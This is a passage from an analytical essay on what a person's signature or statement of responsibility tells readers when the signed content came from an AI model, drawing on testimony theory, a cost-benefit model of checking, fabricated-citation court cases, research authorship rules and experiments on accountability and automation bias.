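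On Lackey's view, the chemist also needs some reason to think that the biologist is reliable, and the obvious reason may mislead her. Suppose the biologist tested 40 earlier claims in her own laboratory before making them, and 38 held up. That record is a good reason to believe her next laboratory result, but a poor reason to believe an answer she copied from a model. A chemist who ignored this difference and believed anything with the biologist's name on it would be rather like Quinn, another of Lackey's characters, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe whatever Kevin said, even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey thinks that when Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn doesn't come to know it.

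### Three things a signer can say

The biologist could pass on the model's answer in any of three wordings. They are easy to confuse, but they commit her to different things.

| What she says | What she commits herself to | What she should be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| "The model says so" | The model gave this answer | A record of the question and the answer |
| "I have checked it" | She carried out a check, and the claim passed | A description of the check and its result |
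| "I stand behind it" | The claim is true, and she will answer for it | Her reasons for believing it |

"The model says so" can be true even when the claim about the enzyme is false. Saying this is like saying "don't take my word for it" and pointing to a source. Hinchman thinks a speaker who does this still asserts the claim but no longer tells it to anyone, in the sense of inviting trust. If the biologist only reports the model's output, she may not even be asserting the claim. The chemist then has to judge the model for herself, which she can do if its record is public but not if nobody has tested it.

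"I have checked it" is a statement about the biologist's own conduct. She was there, so she knows whether it is true, and the chemist can accept her word for it in the ordinary way. Even philosophers who think that testimony only transmits knowledge should be satisfied, because the biologist has this knowledge to transmit. But how much it supports the claim about the enzyme depends on the check. Iizuka gives a formula for this. If *a* is the share of the model's answers that are true, and *b* is the chance that the user correctly recognises a true answer as true and a false one as false, then the share of true answers among those she accepts is

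*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

In Iizuka's example, a system is right 60 percent of the time and a user judges its answers correctly 90 percent of the time, so about 93 percent of the answers she accepts are true. That figure falls to 69 percent if her judgement is right only 60 percent of the time, and to 60 percent if she does no better than a coin toss. The user who is right 90 percent of the time might have disabled the gene and watched whether the bacterium grew, while the one who does no better than chance might have reread the answer and found it convincing. Both could honestly say "I have checked it", so the biologist should say how.

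"I stand behind it" is the strongest commitment of the three, but it gives the least information about where the claim came from. On Hinchman's account, someone who tells others that a claim is true must be able to give a defence of it that would justify her own belief. For a claim that it is raining, "I just looked" is usually enough. If the chemist asks for the biologist's reasons, the biologist will have to cite the model's output or describe a check.

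In the original example, the biologist published the claim under her name with a note that an AI model had produced it. Her name shows readers that she stands behind the claim, but neither her name nor the note shows the chemist whether anybody has tested the enzyme.

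## What a signature tells the person who relies on it

The chemist may still learn something from the biologist's signature. Anyone who will suffer if a claim turns out to be false has a reason to test it before signing, so signed claims might be true more often than unsigned ones. How much more often depends on the signer's situation, which we can describe with a small model.

### A model of checking

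Suppose the biologist uses her AI model for many claims like the one about the enzyme, and can check each claim before she signs it. Five quantities matter:

- *e* is the probability that an output is wrong.
- *c* is what it costs her to check an output.
- *s* is the share of errors that the check catches.
- *d* is the probability that somebody exposes an error she has signed.
- *L* is what an exposed error costs her, in money or reputation.

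If she signs without checking, she expects to lose *edL*. If she checks and discards the errors she finds, she pays *c* and still expects to lose *e*(1 − *s*)*dL* through the errors she missed. So checking is worthwhile for her when

*esdL* > *c*.

If she checks, the share of signed outputs that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *es*),

and if she doesn't, it is simply *e*.

Suppose a check costs 20 and catches 80 percent of errors, half of the errors she signs come to light, and each error that comes to light costs her 1,000. If 10 percent of outputs are wrong, she expects to lose 50 per output without checking and 30 with checking, so she checks. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. She catches 80 of them and signs the other 920 outputs, of which 20, or about 2.2 percent, are wrong. In the table, one quantity changes at a time.

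| Situation | Loss she avoids by checking (*esdL*) | Does she check at a cost of 20? | Signed outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 10%, *s* = 0.8, *d* = 0.5 | 40 | Yes | 2.2% |
| Errors rarely come to light (*d* = 0.05) | 4 | No | 10% |
| The tool is better (*e* = 4%) | 16 | No | 4% |
| The check catches nothing (*s* = 0) | 0 | No | 10% |

The better tool leaves the chemist worse off. With these figures, the biologist stops checking once fewer than 5 percent of outputs are wrong, and the chemist then receives all of the tool's errors. The tool's error rate would have to fall below 2.2 percent for the chemist to be as well off as with the worse tool. Reducing the cost of checking from 20 to 10 would also solve the problem, because the biologist would then check the better tool's outputs too, and only 0.8 percent of those she signed would be wrong.

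When *s* is 0, no penalty makes checking worthwhile, because the biologist can't tell good outputs from bad ones. A large enough penalty could stop her from signing anything, but the chemist would then lose 90 true claims for every 10 false ones avoided.

The model so far assumes that she loses nothing by discarding an output. If publishing a claim is worth *B* to her, whether or not it is true, she loses *B* every time she finds an error, and checks only when *es*(*dL* − *B*) > *c*. In the first row of the table, a *B* of 300 would reduce the benefit of checking from 40 to 16, so she would stop checking. Researchers who badly need to publish therefore have less reason to look for errors in their work.

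Her decision also depends on what she believes about the tool. If she thinks 2 percent of its outputs are wrong when the true figure is 10 percent, she expects checking to save her only 8, so she signs without checking. This matters especially for opaque tools, because someone who can't follow how a tool works and has no test results can easily be wrong about *e*.

Her signature can be evidence even if she does no checking. If she has promised to cover the chemist's losses, as in the earlier example, she will publish only claims she thinks are very likely true. The chemist can then infer from her signature that she is that confident, which is useful if she is a good judge of such claims, but not if her confidence comes from how plausible the model's answer sounded.

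### What the chemist has to know

Suppose two journals require the same statement of responsibility, but half of the errors in one come to light and only one in twenty in the other. In the model, 2.2 percent of the signed claims in the first journal are wrong, compared with 10 percent in the second. In the earlier example, the chemist should spend a year on the enzyme only if the claim is more than about 91 percent likely to be true. So she should start the project if she reads the claim in the first journal but not if she reads it in the second, even though the biologist's signed statement, which is all she sees, is the same in both.

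To use the signature as evidence, she therefore needs some idea of how often the tool is wrong, how good the biologist's check is, and what happens to people who sign false claims. Only the institution that holds signers to account is likely to know the last of these, and its methods also have to be reliable. If a journal's investigators overlook most false claims, *d* is low however severe the official penalty is. If they often punish people whose claims are true, careful checking does little to protect signers.

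Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a similar division of labour for algorithms that make decisions about the public. Experts validate, audit and monitor a model to establish grounds for thinking it reliable. Ordinary people can't do this, but they are entitled to an assurance that these grounds exist and are good enough. A signature can be such an assurance, but the chemist still depends on somebody having done the experts' work.

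### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

Courts have more experience than any other institution with people signing for bad AI outputs. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a signed filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The judge is therefore supposed to be able to infer from the signature that somebody has checked those arguments.

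The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers used ChatGPT for research in a personal injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name was on a fake opinion. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". He punished them for failing as gatekeepers and for defending the fake cases, as well as for the original mistake.

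The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would keep lawyers from making similar mistakes, but two years later he called this hope naive (Willison, 2025). Charlotin's database of hallucinations in legal filings held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), 1,455 by May 2026, and 2,334 in late November (Robert, 2026). But the number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

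These counts don't show how often signed filings contain invented cases. Charlotin includes only matters that a court has addressed, and says the total number of fake citations is necessarily larger. If people made 500,000 filings with AI's help in the third quarter and courts caught half of the bad ones, the 376 recorded cases would mean that about 0.15 percent of those filings were bad. If there were only 50,000 such filings and courts caught one bad filing in twenty, the rate would be about 15 percent. A falling count could mean that signers are checking more, that models are producing fewer fake citations, or that judges have stopped writing about every incident.

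The counts also don't show that lawyers are especially careless. Hicks notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Of 100 British entries that Lee (2026) collected in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64 percent involve self-represented people and 18 percent involve lawyers. Lee warns that these figures don't establish how often either group makes mistakes.

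### Why signers did not check

A study of the models gives a better idea of *e* than the court cases do. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 resulting citations. The earliest models invented around 25 percent of them, the best, from mid-2024, invented 1.23 percent, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57 percent. Newer models seem to have improved, since Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a Stanford finding that the latest ones hardly ever invent references.

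Even the lowest rate of invented citations in Liu and colleagues' study should have made lawyers check. If the errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one invented case about 22 percent of the time. With a fine of $5,000 and an even chance of exposure, looking up all the citations would take about an hour and save the signer an average of $550. But a lawyer who believed that the AI invented only one citation in 1,000 would expect to save about $50, and might not check. Liu and colleagues report that lawyers who didn't check have blamed a lack of time, and that people without lawyers often don't know that AI can invent cases. These people also lack subscriptions to legal databases, so checking takes them more time or money, and they have no licence to lose. They have the same duty to stand behind a filing, but nearly every other factor in this calculation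 makes them less likely to check.

Courts have responded mainly by raising *L*. In June 2026 a Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150, the highest such figure in the country according to an expert in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case over false citations and ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who discovered them. Paying the people who find the errors also raises *d*, because it gives opponents a reason to look.

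Some judges say that smaller sanctions failed to deter people. They may be right, but judges see only the signers who weren't deterred. No database records the lawyers who read about *Mata* and then looked up all their citations.

In other cases, a bigger penalty probably wouldn't have prevented the errors. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes a California case in which the judge asked lawyers to explain false citations, and their revised brief still contained some. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief with more fake cases in it. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist and removed the quotation marks, but left the inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.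 In each case the signer knew that the other side or the court was reading closely, so *d* was near 1, but the signer's check still failed.

Judges also have to decide how to treat signers who take responsibility for errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. That seems fair to him, and leniency may encourage people to report their own mistakes. But it also lowers *L* for anyone who signs at the last minute without checking. If taking responsibility reduced the loss for an exposed error from 1,000 to 300, the biologist in the first row of the table would save only 12 by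 checking and would stop checking.

### Errors that a lookup misses

Searching for a case shows whether it exists, but not whether it supports the argument. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counts 2,203 court matters in Charlotin's database, 933 of which involve a real authority cited for a claim it does not support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that real sources differ in authority. A dissenting opinion and a statute in force can't support the same claim, and a genuine decision may come from the wrong jurisdiction or be out of date.

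Penalties probably do less to prevent the misuse of real cases than the citation of invented ones. Suppose 5 percent of filings cite an invented case, another 5 percent misuse a real one, and the fine for either is 1,000. The other side exposes 80 percent of the invented cases, because a search finds nothing, but only 10 percent of the misused ones. Looking up the citations costs the signer 5 per filing and catches every invented case, which saves her an average of 40 in fines. Reading the decisions costs 60 and catches 80 percent of the misuses, which saves her 4. She will look up the cases but not read them, so about 5 percent of her signed filings will still misuse a real case, the error that is harder to notice. Even a tenfold fine would not quite make reading worthwhile, since it would then save her 40.

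Making checks easier may work better. Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, builds free tools for comparing AI's work with court records. Liu and colleagues tested AI systems as checkers on 1,300 excerpts, many with planted errors. The best system caught 84 percent of the errors overall, but only 53 percent of wrong page references. Judging by its scores, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, which a person has to spend time dismissing.

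Demir tried a cheaper method on the task of choosing which of several legal holdings a court had cited a case for. The right holding was missing from 1,670 of 5,314 questions, and on those questions language models still chose a wrong one between 38 and 86 percent of the time. Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a much cheaper model, which returns probabilities instead of text, chose the same option. Disputed answers went to a person for review. This halved the number of wrong citations.

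In the model, that check has an *s* of about 0.5 and a very low *c*. If 4 percent of outputs are wrong, the biologist doesn't run her good check, which costs 20. A check that catches half of the errors saves her 10, so she will run it if it costs less than 10, and 2 percent of her signed outputs will be wrong instead of 4 percent. A weaker check can therefore be better for the recipient if the signer runs it and would skip the stronger one.

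Some courts are changing what the signature means. Florida now requires filings to include verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty to verify, and Texas has proposed that signers represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, as Demir notes. Under a duty to verify, signing a filing means claiming to have checked it, rather than only standing behind it. This doesn't make the check any better, but the signer knows which check the court expects, and a lawyer who signs without doing it makes a false statement about her own conduct.

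### Signing for scientific work

An opposing lawyer has a professional interest in finding a false citation, but the reader of a scientific paper usually doesn't. The best measurement of invented citations in papers is an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers contained 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone, and finds that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of them. This is much better evidence than a list of court cases, because the audit checked all the references, including those that had not caused trouble. Most of these papers presumably had human authors who were responsible for their contents.

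ICMJE's rule that authors must be accountable for all aspects of the work tells readers whom to ask when something goes wrong. It may also raise *L* a little, since an author can't blame the AI tool. But it doesn't specify a check or make anyone look for errors, so *s* and *d* stay the same.

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, consider AI systems that can plan and run experiments and draft the paper with little supervision. They hold that these systems can't be authors because they are not moral agents, and that the scientists who use them have three duties:

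- They must oversee the system throughout the research, treating it as if it were a graduate student who will make mistakes.
- They must disclose what it contributed, including the model and version.
- They must answer for the work after publication, by responding to questions, sharing data and correcting errors.

Of these, oversight is the duty most likely to make the results more accurate, because a scientist who follows the work step by step will catch errors that are invisible in the finished paper. Resnik and colleagues also consider the case where the system did nearly everything and no human did enough to count as an author. They would require people to contribute more, preferably from the start, and suggest that someone could audit the data or reproduce an experiment. If the biologist disabled the gene herself to qualify as an author, the authorship rule would have led to the test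 that the chemist wants.

Other parts of the proposal are about blame. Scientists do not usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for a student's misconduct, and Resnik and colleagues admit that it may seem harsh to hold someone fully responsible for an AI system's. They reply that it would be morally indefensible for nobody to be responsible. This is a reason to hold someone responsible, but not to expect fewer errors. The threat of punishment could still change behaviour. US rules allow a finding of research misconduct for recklessness, and Resnik and colleagues think that using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output is reckless. That would greatly raise *L* for the biologist who publishes unreviewed answers, though they note that such a charge would be unprecedented. They also describe authorship requirements as ethical ideals, not legally enforceable rules,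 which suggests that *d* will stay low.

Their most useful idea for the chemist may be a minor one, which is to give each AI system a tracking identifier that links it to the publications it helped to produce, so that people can find out whether it tends to make a particular kind of error. People could use this record to estimate *e*, which they can't do from any statement of responsibility. Resnik and colleagues point out that the systems keep changing, so one version's record may not tell people much about the next.

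The *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (Zerbato 2026) calls for individual researchers to keep "epistemic control", which means enough understanding and judgement to direct their own research and assess it critically. Researchers must be able to justify their claims, explain their methods and stand behind their conclusions, and may delegate a task to AI only if they can exercise meaningful responsibility for it. The declaration also warns that human oversight can become approval in name only when people accept confident AI assessments without scrutiny.

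If the biologist followed these principles, she couldn't publish the enzyme claim as it stands, because her only justification for it is the model's answer. So the declaration could raise *s* among researchers who take it seriously. But it isn't presented as binding, and a researcher who signs it and changes nothing runs no new risk. Under one provision, researchers should report an AI system as a research instrument if it forms part of the evidence for a claim. This would help readers directly by prompting them to ask what they would ask about any other instrument, such as who calibrated it.

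### Records of what the AI decided

Readers learn very little from a short statement that researchers used AI. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask whether authors used AI but not which choices it shaped, although AI systems now help researchers decide what to study. Trattner proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. According to UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking*, a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models found that the papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded the decisions it influenced. *Disclosure is not documentation* similarly complains that authors can satisfy a journal's policy with a declaration that doesn't let readers inspect the work.

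Suppose an AI system suggests 20 ways to analyse a set of data that contains no real effect, and each has a 5 percent chance of producing a positive result by luck. If the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent. If the biologist publishes only a successful analysis, even a careful reviewer who repeats it will get the same result and find nothing wrong. A record of all 20 attempts would reveal the problem. Similarly, the chemist would think differently about the enzyme if she knew that the biologist had asked the model six times and got this answer twice.

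So a decision record can raise both *s* and *d* by giving co-authors and critics something to examine, but only if it is honest and somebody reads it. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, suggests some demand for such records, since researchers may need to know which sources an AI agent left out and whether it followed the method they asked for.

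Others think journals should ask for less. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that demanding and vague reporting rules have led authors to hide their AI use, and that publishers should concentrate on accountability instead. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, adds that collecting a disclosure doesn't make authors better at checking whether their results support their conclusions, and that dishonest authors can leave the box unticked. A *Nature* survey cited in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* suggests that many would. In it, 17 percent of mid-career researchers admitted using AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47 percent said they would be willing to.

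These are good objections to asking for a bare statement that AI was involved. They are weaker objections to asking for records, because the chemist cares less about whether AI wrote a paragraph than about whether anyone tested the enzyme. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* takes a sensible middle position for the life sciences. Logging every exchange with a model is neither practical nor necessary, but researchers should be ready to state which models they used, for what purpose, how they verified the outputs and what judgement they applied. The answer about verification could take a single sentence, and it would be more useful to the chemist than the rest of the biologist's statement of responsibility.

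Enforcement is the weak point of all these proposals. Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing* recommends random audits or AI-detection checks, with guidance for first offences and retractions or bans for repeated ones. These checks would raise *d* for authors who break the rules on AI use, but an author can follow every rule and still publish a false claim. Journals could learn more by retesting claims. Suppose a journal picked 200 signed claims at random, had another laboratory repeat the key experiment for each, and found that 5 were false. The share of false claims in the journal would plausibly be between 1 and 6 percent, or a little higher if the retests missed some. If the retesting laboratory was reliable, the chemist could use that figure without knowing the biologist's costs or fears.

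## Experiments on whether accountable people check AI better

The checking model assumes that a person who stands to lose from an error will look for it if looking is easy enough. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how accountability affects judgement, and more recently researchers have tested people who use AI. If accountability reliably made people better at catching a tool's mistakes, the chemist could treat the biologist's signature as a sign that somebody had caught some of them.

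People can use an AI less without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose the biologist's model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are true. If fear of blame makes her discard 25 at random, she will lose about 20 true answers and 5 false ones, and about 80 percent of the rest will still be true. Accountability helps the chemist only if it makes the biologist better at telling false answers from true ones, and an experiment that only counts how often people follow advice can't show whether it does.

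### When accountability improves judgement

Lerner and Tetlock's review of the psychological research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly special conditions. People are most careful and self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy and asks how they reached their judgement. Under other conditions accountability may do nothing, or make a bias worse.

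*Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on accountability, explains that the model behind these findings assumes people want approval and want to avoid mental effort. If they know their audience's views, the easiest way to get approval is to agree. In an early experiment by Philip Tetlock, people took positions on controversial social issues. Those who knew their audience's views moved towards them, while those who didn't showed more complex reasoning in their private notes.

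The effect of accountability also depends on when people learn of it. People tend to give too much weight to the evidence they see first. Tetlock found that accountability reduced this bias, but only in people who knew about it before they saw the evidence. People who learn after making a decision that they must justify it tend to defend it instead. Some experiments found that this made them stick with a failing plan, though Sluga notes that a later attempt did not replicate the effect.

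Journals usually ask for a statement of responsibility when the paper is finished. By then the biologist may have told her colleagues about the enzyme, so the statement could lead her to look for reasons the claim is right. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* who stood by invented cases after the court questioned them may have been defending themselves in this way. If the biologist answers to a head of department who is proud of having bought the model, she might also conform to his view and accept its output, since that is the easiest way to please him.

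Professionals also seem to conform. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy in which accountability sometimes led staff from several agencies to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists flawed performance evaluations and wasted resources among other harms researchers have linked to accountability. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends careful field trials before anyone relies on it to improve analysts' judgement.

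Later research compares *process accountability*, having to explain how one reached a judgement, with *outcome accountability*, having to answer for how it turned out. According to Sluga, the experiments in which accountability helped usually had people explain their reasoning. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* also reports that experiments favour process accountability, though it finds blind spots in this research.

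For the biologist, outcome accountability would mean losing standing if the claim about the enzyme turned out to be false, which might take years to discover or never be discovered. Process accountability would mean showing a reviewer how she had tested the claim, which she could do before publication. But a reviewer who can't tell a good test from a bad one may reward a tidy description of a bad test.

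### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to use an automated aid in place of careful checking. It leads to *omission errors*, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and *commission errors*, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. Over eight sessions, they had to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and respond to 100 events. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

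The aid failed to mention six of the events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted them, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

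A 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students used an imperfect aid in a similar flight simulation and were held accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed, or how well they tracked the target. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias and made students better at rejecting wrong advice, but accountability for speed or tracking did not. Similarly, a journal that holds authors accountable for disclosing AI use may get better disclosure without better checking.

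The result did not fully carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a flight simulator experiment had no significant effect, though pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar pattern. Perhaps an experimenter's reminder adds little for pilots, who are responsible for their passengers' lives every working day. The link with felt accountability is also hard to interpret, because careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

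Two other experiments also had conflicting results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. The students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment on hiring with an AI tool in which emphasising users' responsibility for the final decision didn't help. It helped to show them ratings on several factors instead of a single score, which gave them something to check.

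### Doctors and responsibility for a diagnosis

The experiment closest to signing for an AI output is by Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed 96 of them, 24 in each group, having planned the analysis in advance. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, and could then revise their own answer if the two differed. The groups differed in what the system told them about responsibility:

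| Group | Final diagnoses that were correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility on the physician | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders when the physician and the AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference to accuracy, but with only 24 physicians in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10. Physicians who shared responsibility were less accurate, though this could have been chance. They were clearly worse at judging how likely they were to be right, perhaps because they felt that the AI was partly responsible, but Liu and Wu did not measure this.

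The reminders produced a gain of 1.25 correct diagnoses per ten cases. This is encouraging, but it is unclear whether accountability caused the gain. A message that appears at the moment of disagreement may work simply by making people stop and think. Testing this would require another group that saw a message at the same moment with no mention of responsibility.

It is also unclear whether the reminders helped physicians reject wrong advice, because Liu and Wu do not report results separately for right and wrong advice. Physicians who got reminders changed their diagnoses more often than those who had full responsibility, and their first diagnoses were no better than other groups', so much of the gain may have come from accepting good advice. When a physician agreed with the AI, the system moved on to the next case, so nobody rechecked a diagnosis that both had got wrong.

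### Paying people to be right

A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to be careful, but it isn't full accountability, because they don't have to explain themselves to anyone. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Haduong and Smith chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on about half of them.

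In the first experiment, 40 workers expected a fixed payment. Another 45 lost money from a potential bonus for each wrong answer, 80 cents on some reviews and 10 cents on others. On the 80-cent reviews, the second group corrected their own mistakes after good advice more often than workers on fixed pay, but they were no better at sticking to a correct answer when the advice was wrong. On the 10-cent reviews, they were worse than workers on fixed pay at sticking to a correct answer. All the differences were tiny.

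Haduong and Smith conclude that higher stakes improve the use of AI advice, partly because people rejected wrong advice more often on the 80-cent reviews than on the 10-cent ones. That comparison is less relevant here because the 10-cent stakes had made people worse. Overall accuracy was close to chance, at 48 percent with fixed pay and 49 percent with bonuses. In a second experiment with 76 workers, in which the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, the gain from high stakes was no longer significant and accuracy was again 49 percent.

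Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a simple model of why people defer to AI. Let *γ* be the reward for a right answer, *β* the penalty for a wrong one and *λ* the cost of the effort of working out one's own answer. If the AI is right with probability *P*(AI) and the person with probability *P*(H), it pays to accept the AI's answer when

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*).

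Suppose someone who would be right 80 percent of the time on her own earns 6 pence for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of working it out. She does best to accept the AI's answer whenever it is at least 63 percent likely to be right, even if she is more likely to be right herself. If a right answer earned 60 pence, the threshold would rise to 78 percent. Higher stakes therefore reduce overreliance, but only in people who can do better than the AI.

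To test a cheaper remedy, Holstein and colleagues paid 180 online participants to identify up to 30 distorted pictures in five minutes. For each picture, participants could accept the AI's answer or choose their own. A third of them earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another third earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen it themselves. The rest also earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus 6 more if they had chosen it themselves on a picture where the AI was unsure.

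| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer where the AI does better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted the AI's answer where people do better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy on all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses mainly reduced the use of advice on all pictures, especially those where the advice was better than people's own judgement. The bonus on every picture also encouraged people to game the system by choosing to answer themselves and then giving the AI's answer. One participant admitted doing this when they were already fairly sure and the AI agreed. The targeted bonus did better, raising accuracy by about 7 points on the pictures where people have the advantage.

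Holstein and colleagues report these gains as highly significant, but the overall gain of one percentage point is only 0.09 standard deviations. A difference that small between groups of 60 people would ordinarily be indistinguishable from chance. The fall in reliance, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

### Explanations that shift responsibility to the AI

People may also check less if they feel that the AI is responsible for the result. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI's advice was wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw feature-by-feature SHAP explanations of its estimates.

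Over the 12 tasks, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 0.6 times, so the advice made them slightly less accurate overall. Those who afterwards rated the AI as more responsible for the outcome had adopted more of its wrong answers, but there was no clear link with adopting its right ones.

Matschak and colleagues propose that explanations make an AI system seem more transparent, which leads people to trust it more, hold it more responsible, and so accept more bad advice. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent adopted fewer wrong answers. Overall, though, finding the AI more transparent went with adopting more wrong answers.

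Participants who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent, but the evidence that the explanations shifted responsibility to it is weak. The correlation between seeing explanations and holding the AI responsible was only 0.10, which could easily be chance among 200 people. The study also didn't assign participants to feel more or less responsible. They gave their ratings after finishing the task, so those who had often followed the AI may have held it responsible for that reason. The study makes it plausible that shifting responsibility reduces people's resistance to wrong advice, but it doesn't show that making people accountable would restore that resistance.

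Matschak and colleagues suggest several safeguards, including reminding users that the final decision is theirs or making them justify a change of mind. The results from the hiring experiment and from the physicians with full responsibility give little reason to expect a reminder alone to help much. Requiring a justification is closer to the process accountability that worked in earlier experiments.

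### Money, scrutiny and the law

These experiments attach different consequences to an error, and results for one consequence may not hold for another. Money affects behaviour, but the bonuses improved accuracy only slightly at best. People also respond to exactly what the money rewards. A bonus for working independently led many people to appear to work independently.

The best evidence is for having to explain oneself to somebody, and it comes mainly from the study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. But this can also slow people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources together with an AI agent. The half who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent and took more time. Whether sharing more is good depends on the task, but an institution that wants people to justify their decisions has to allow time for it.

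None of the experiments exposed anyone to legal liability. Liu and Wu suggest that liability pressure alone may not overcome cognitive biases, but their physicians worked on written cases and only read a statement about responsibility. A real threat of a lawsuit might make physicians check the AI more, or it might make them follow the AI whenever they thought a court would ask why they had ignored it, which would be conformity to a known audience.

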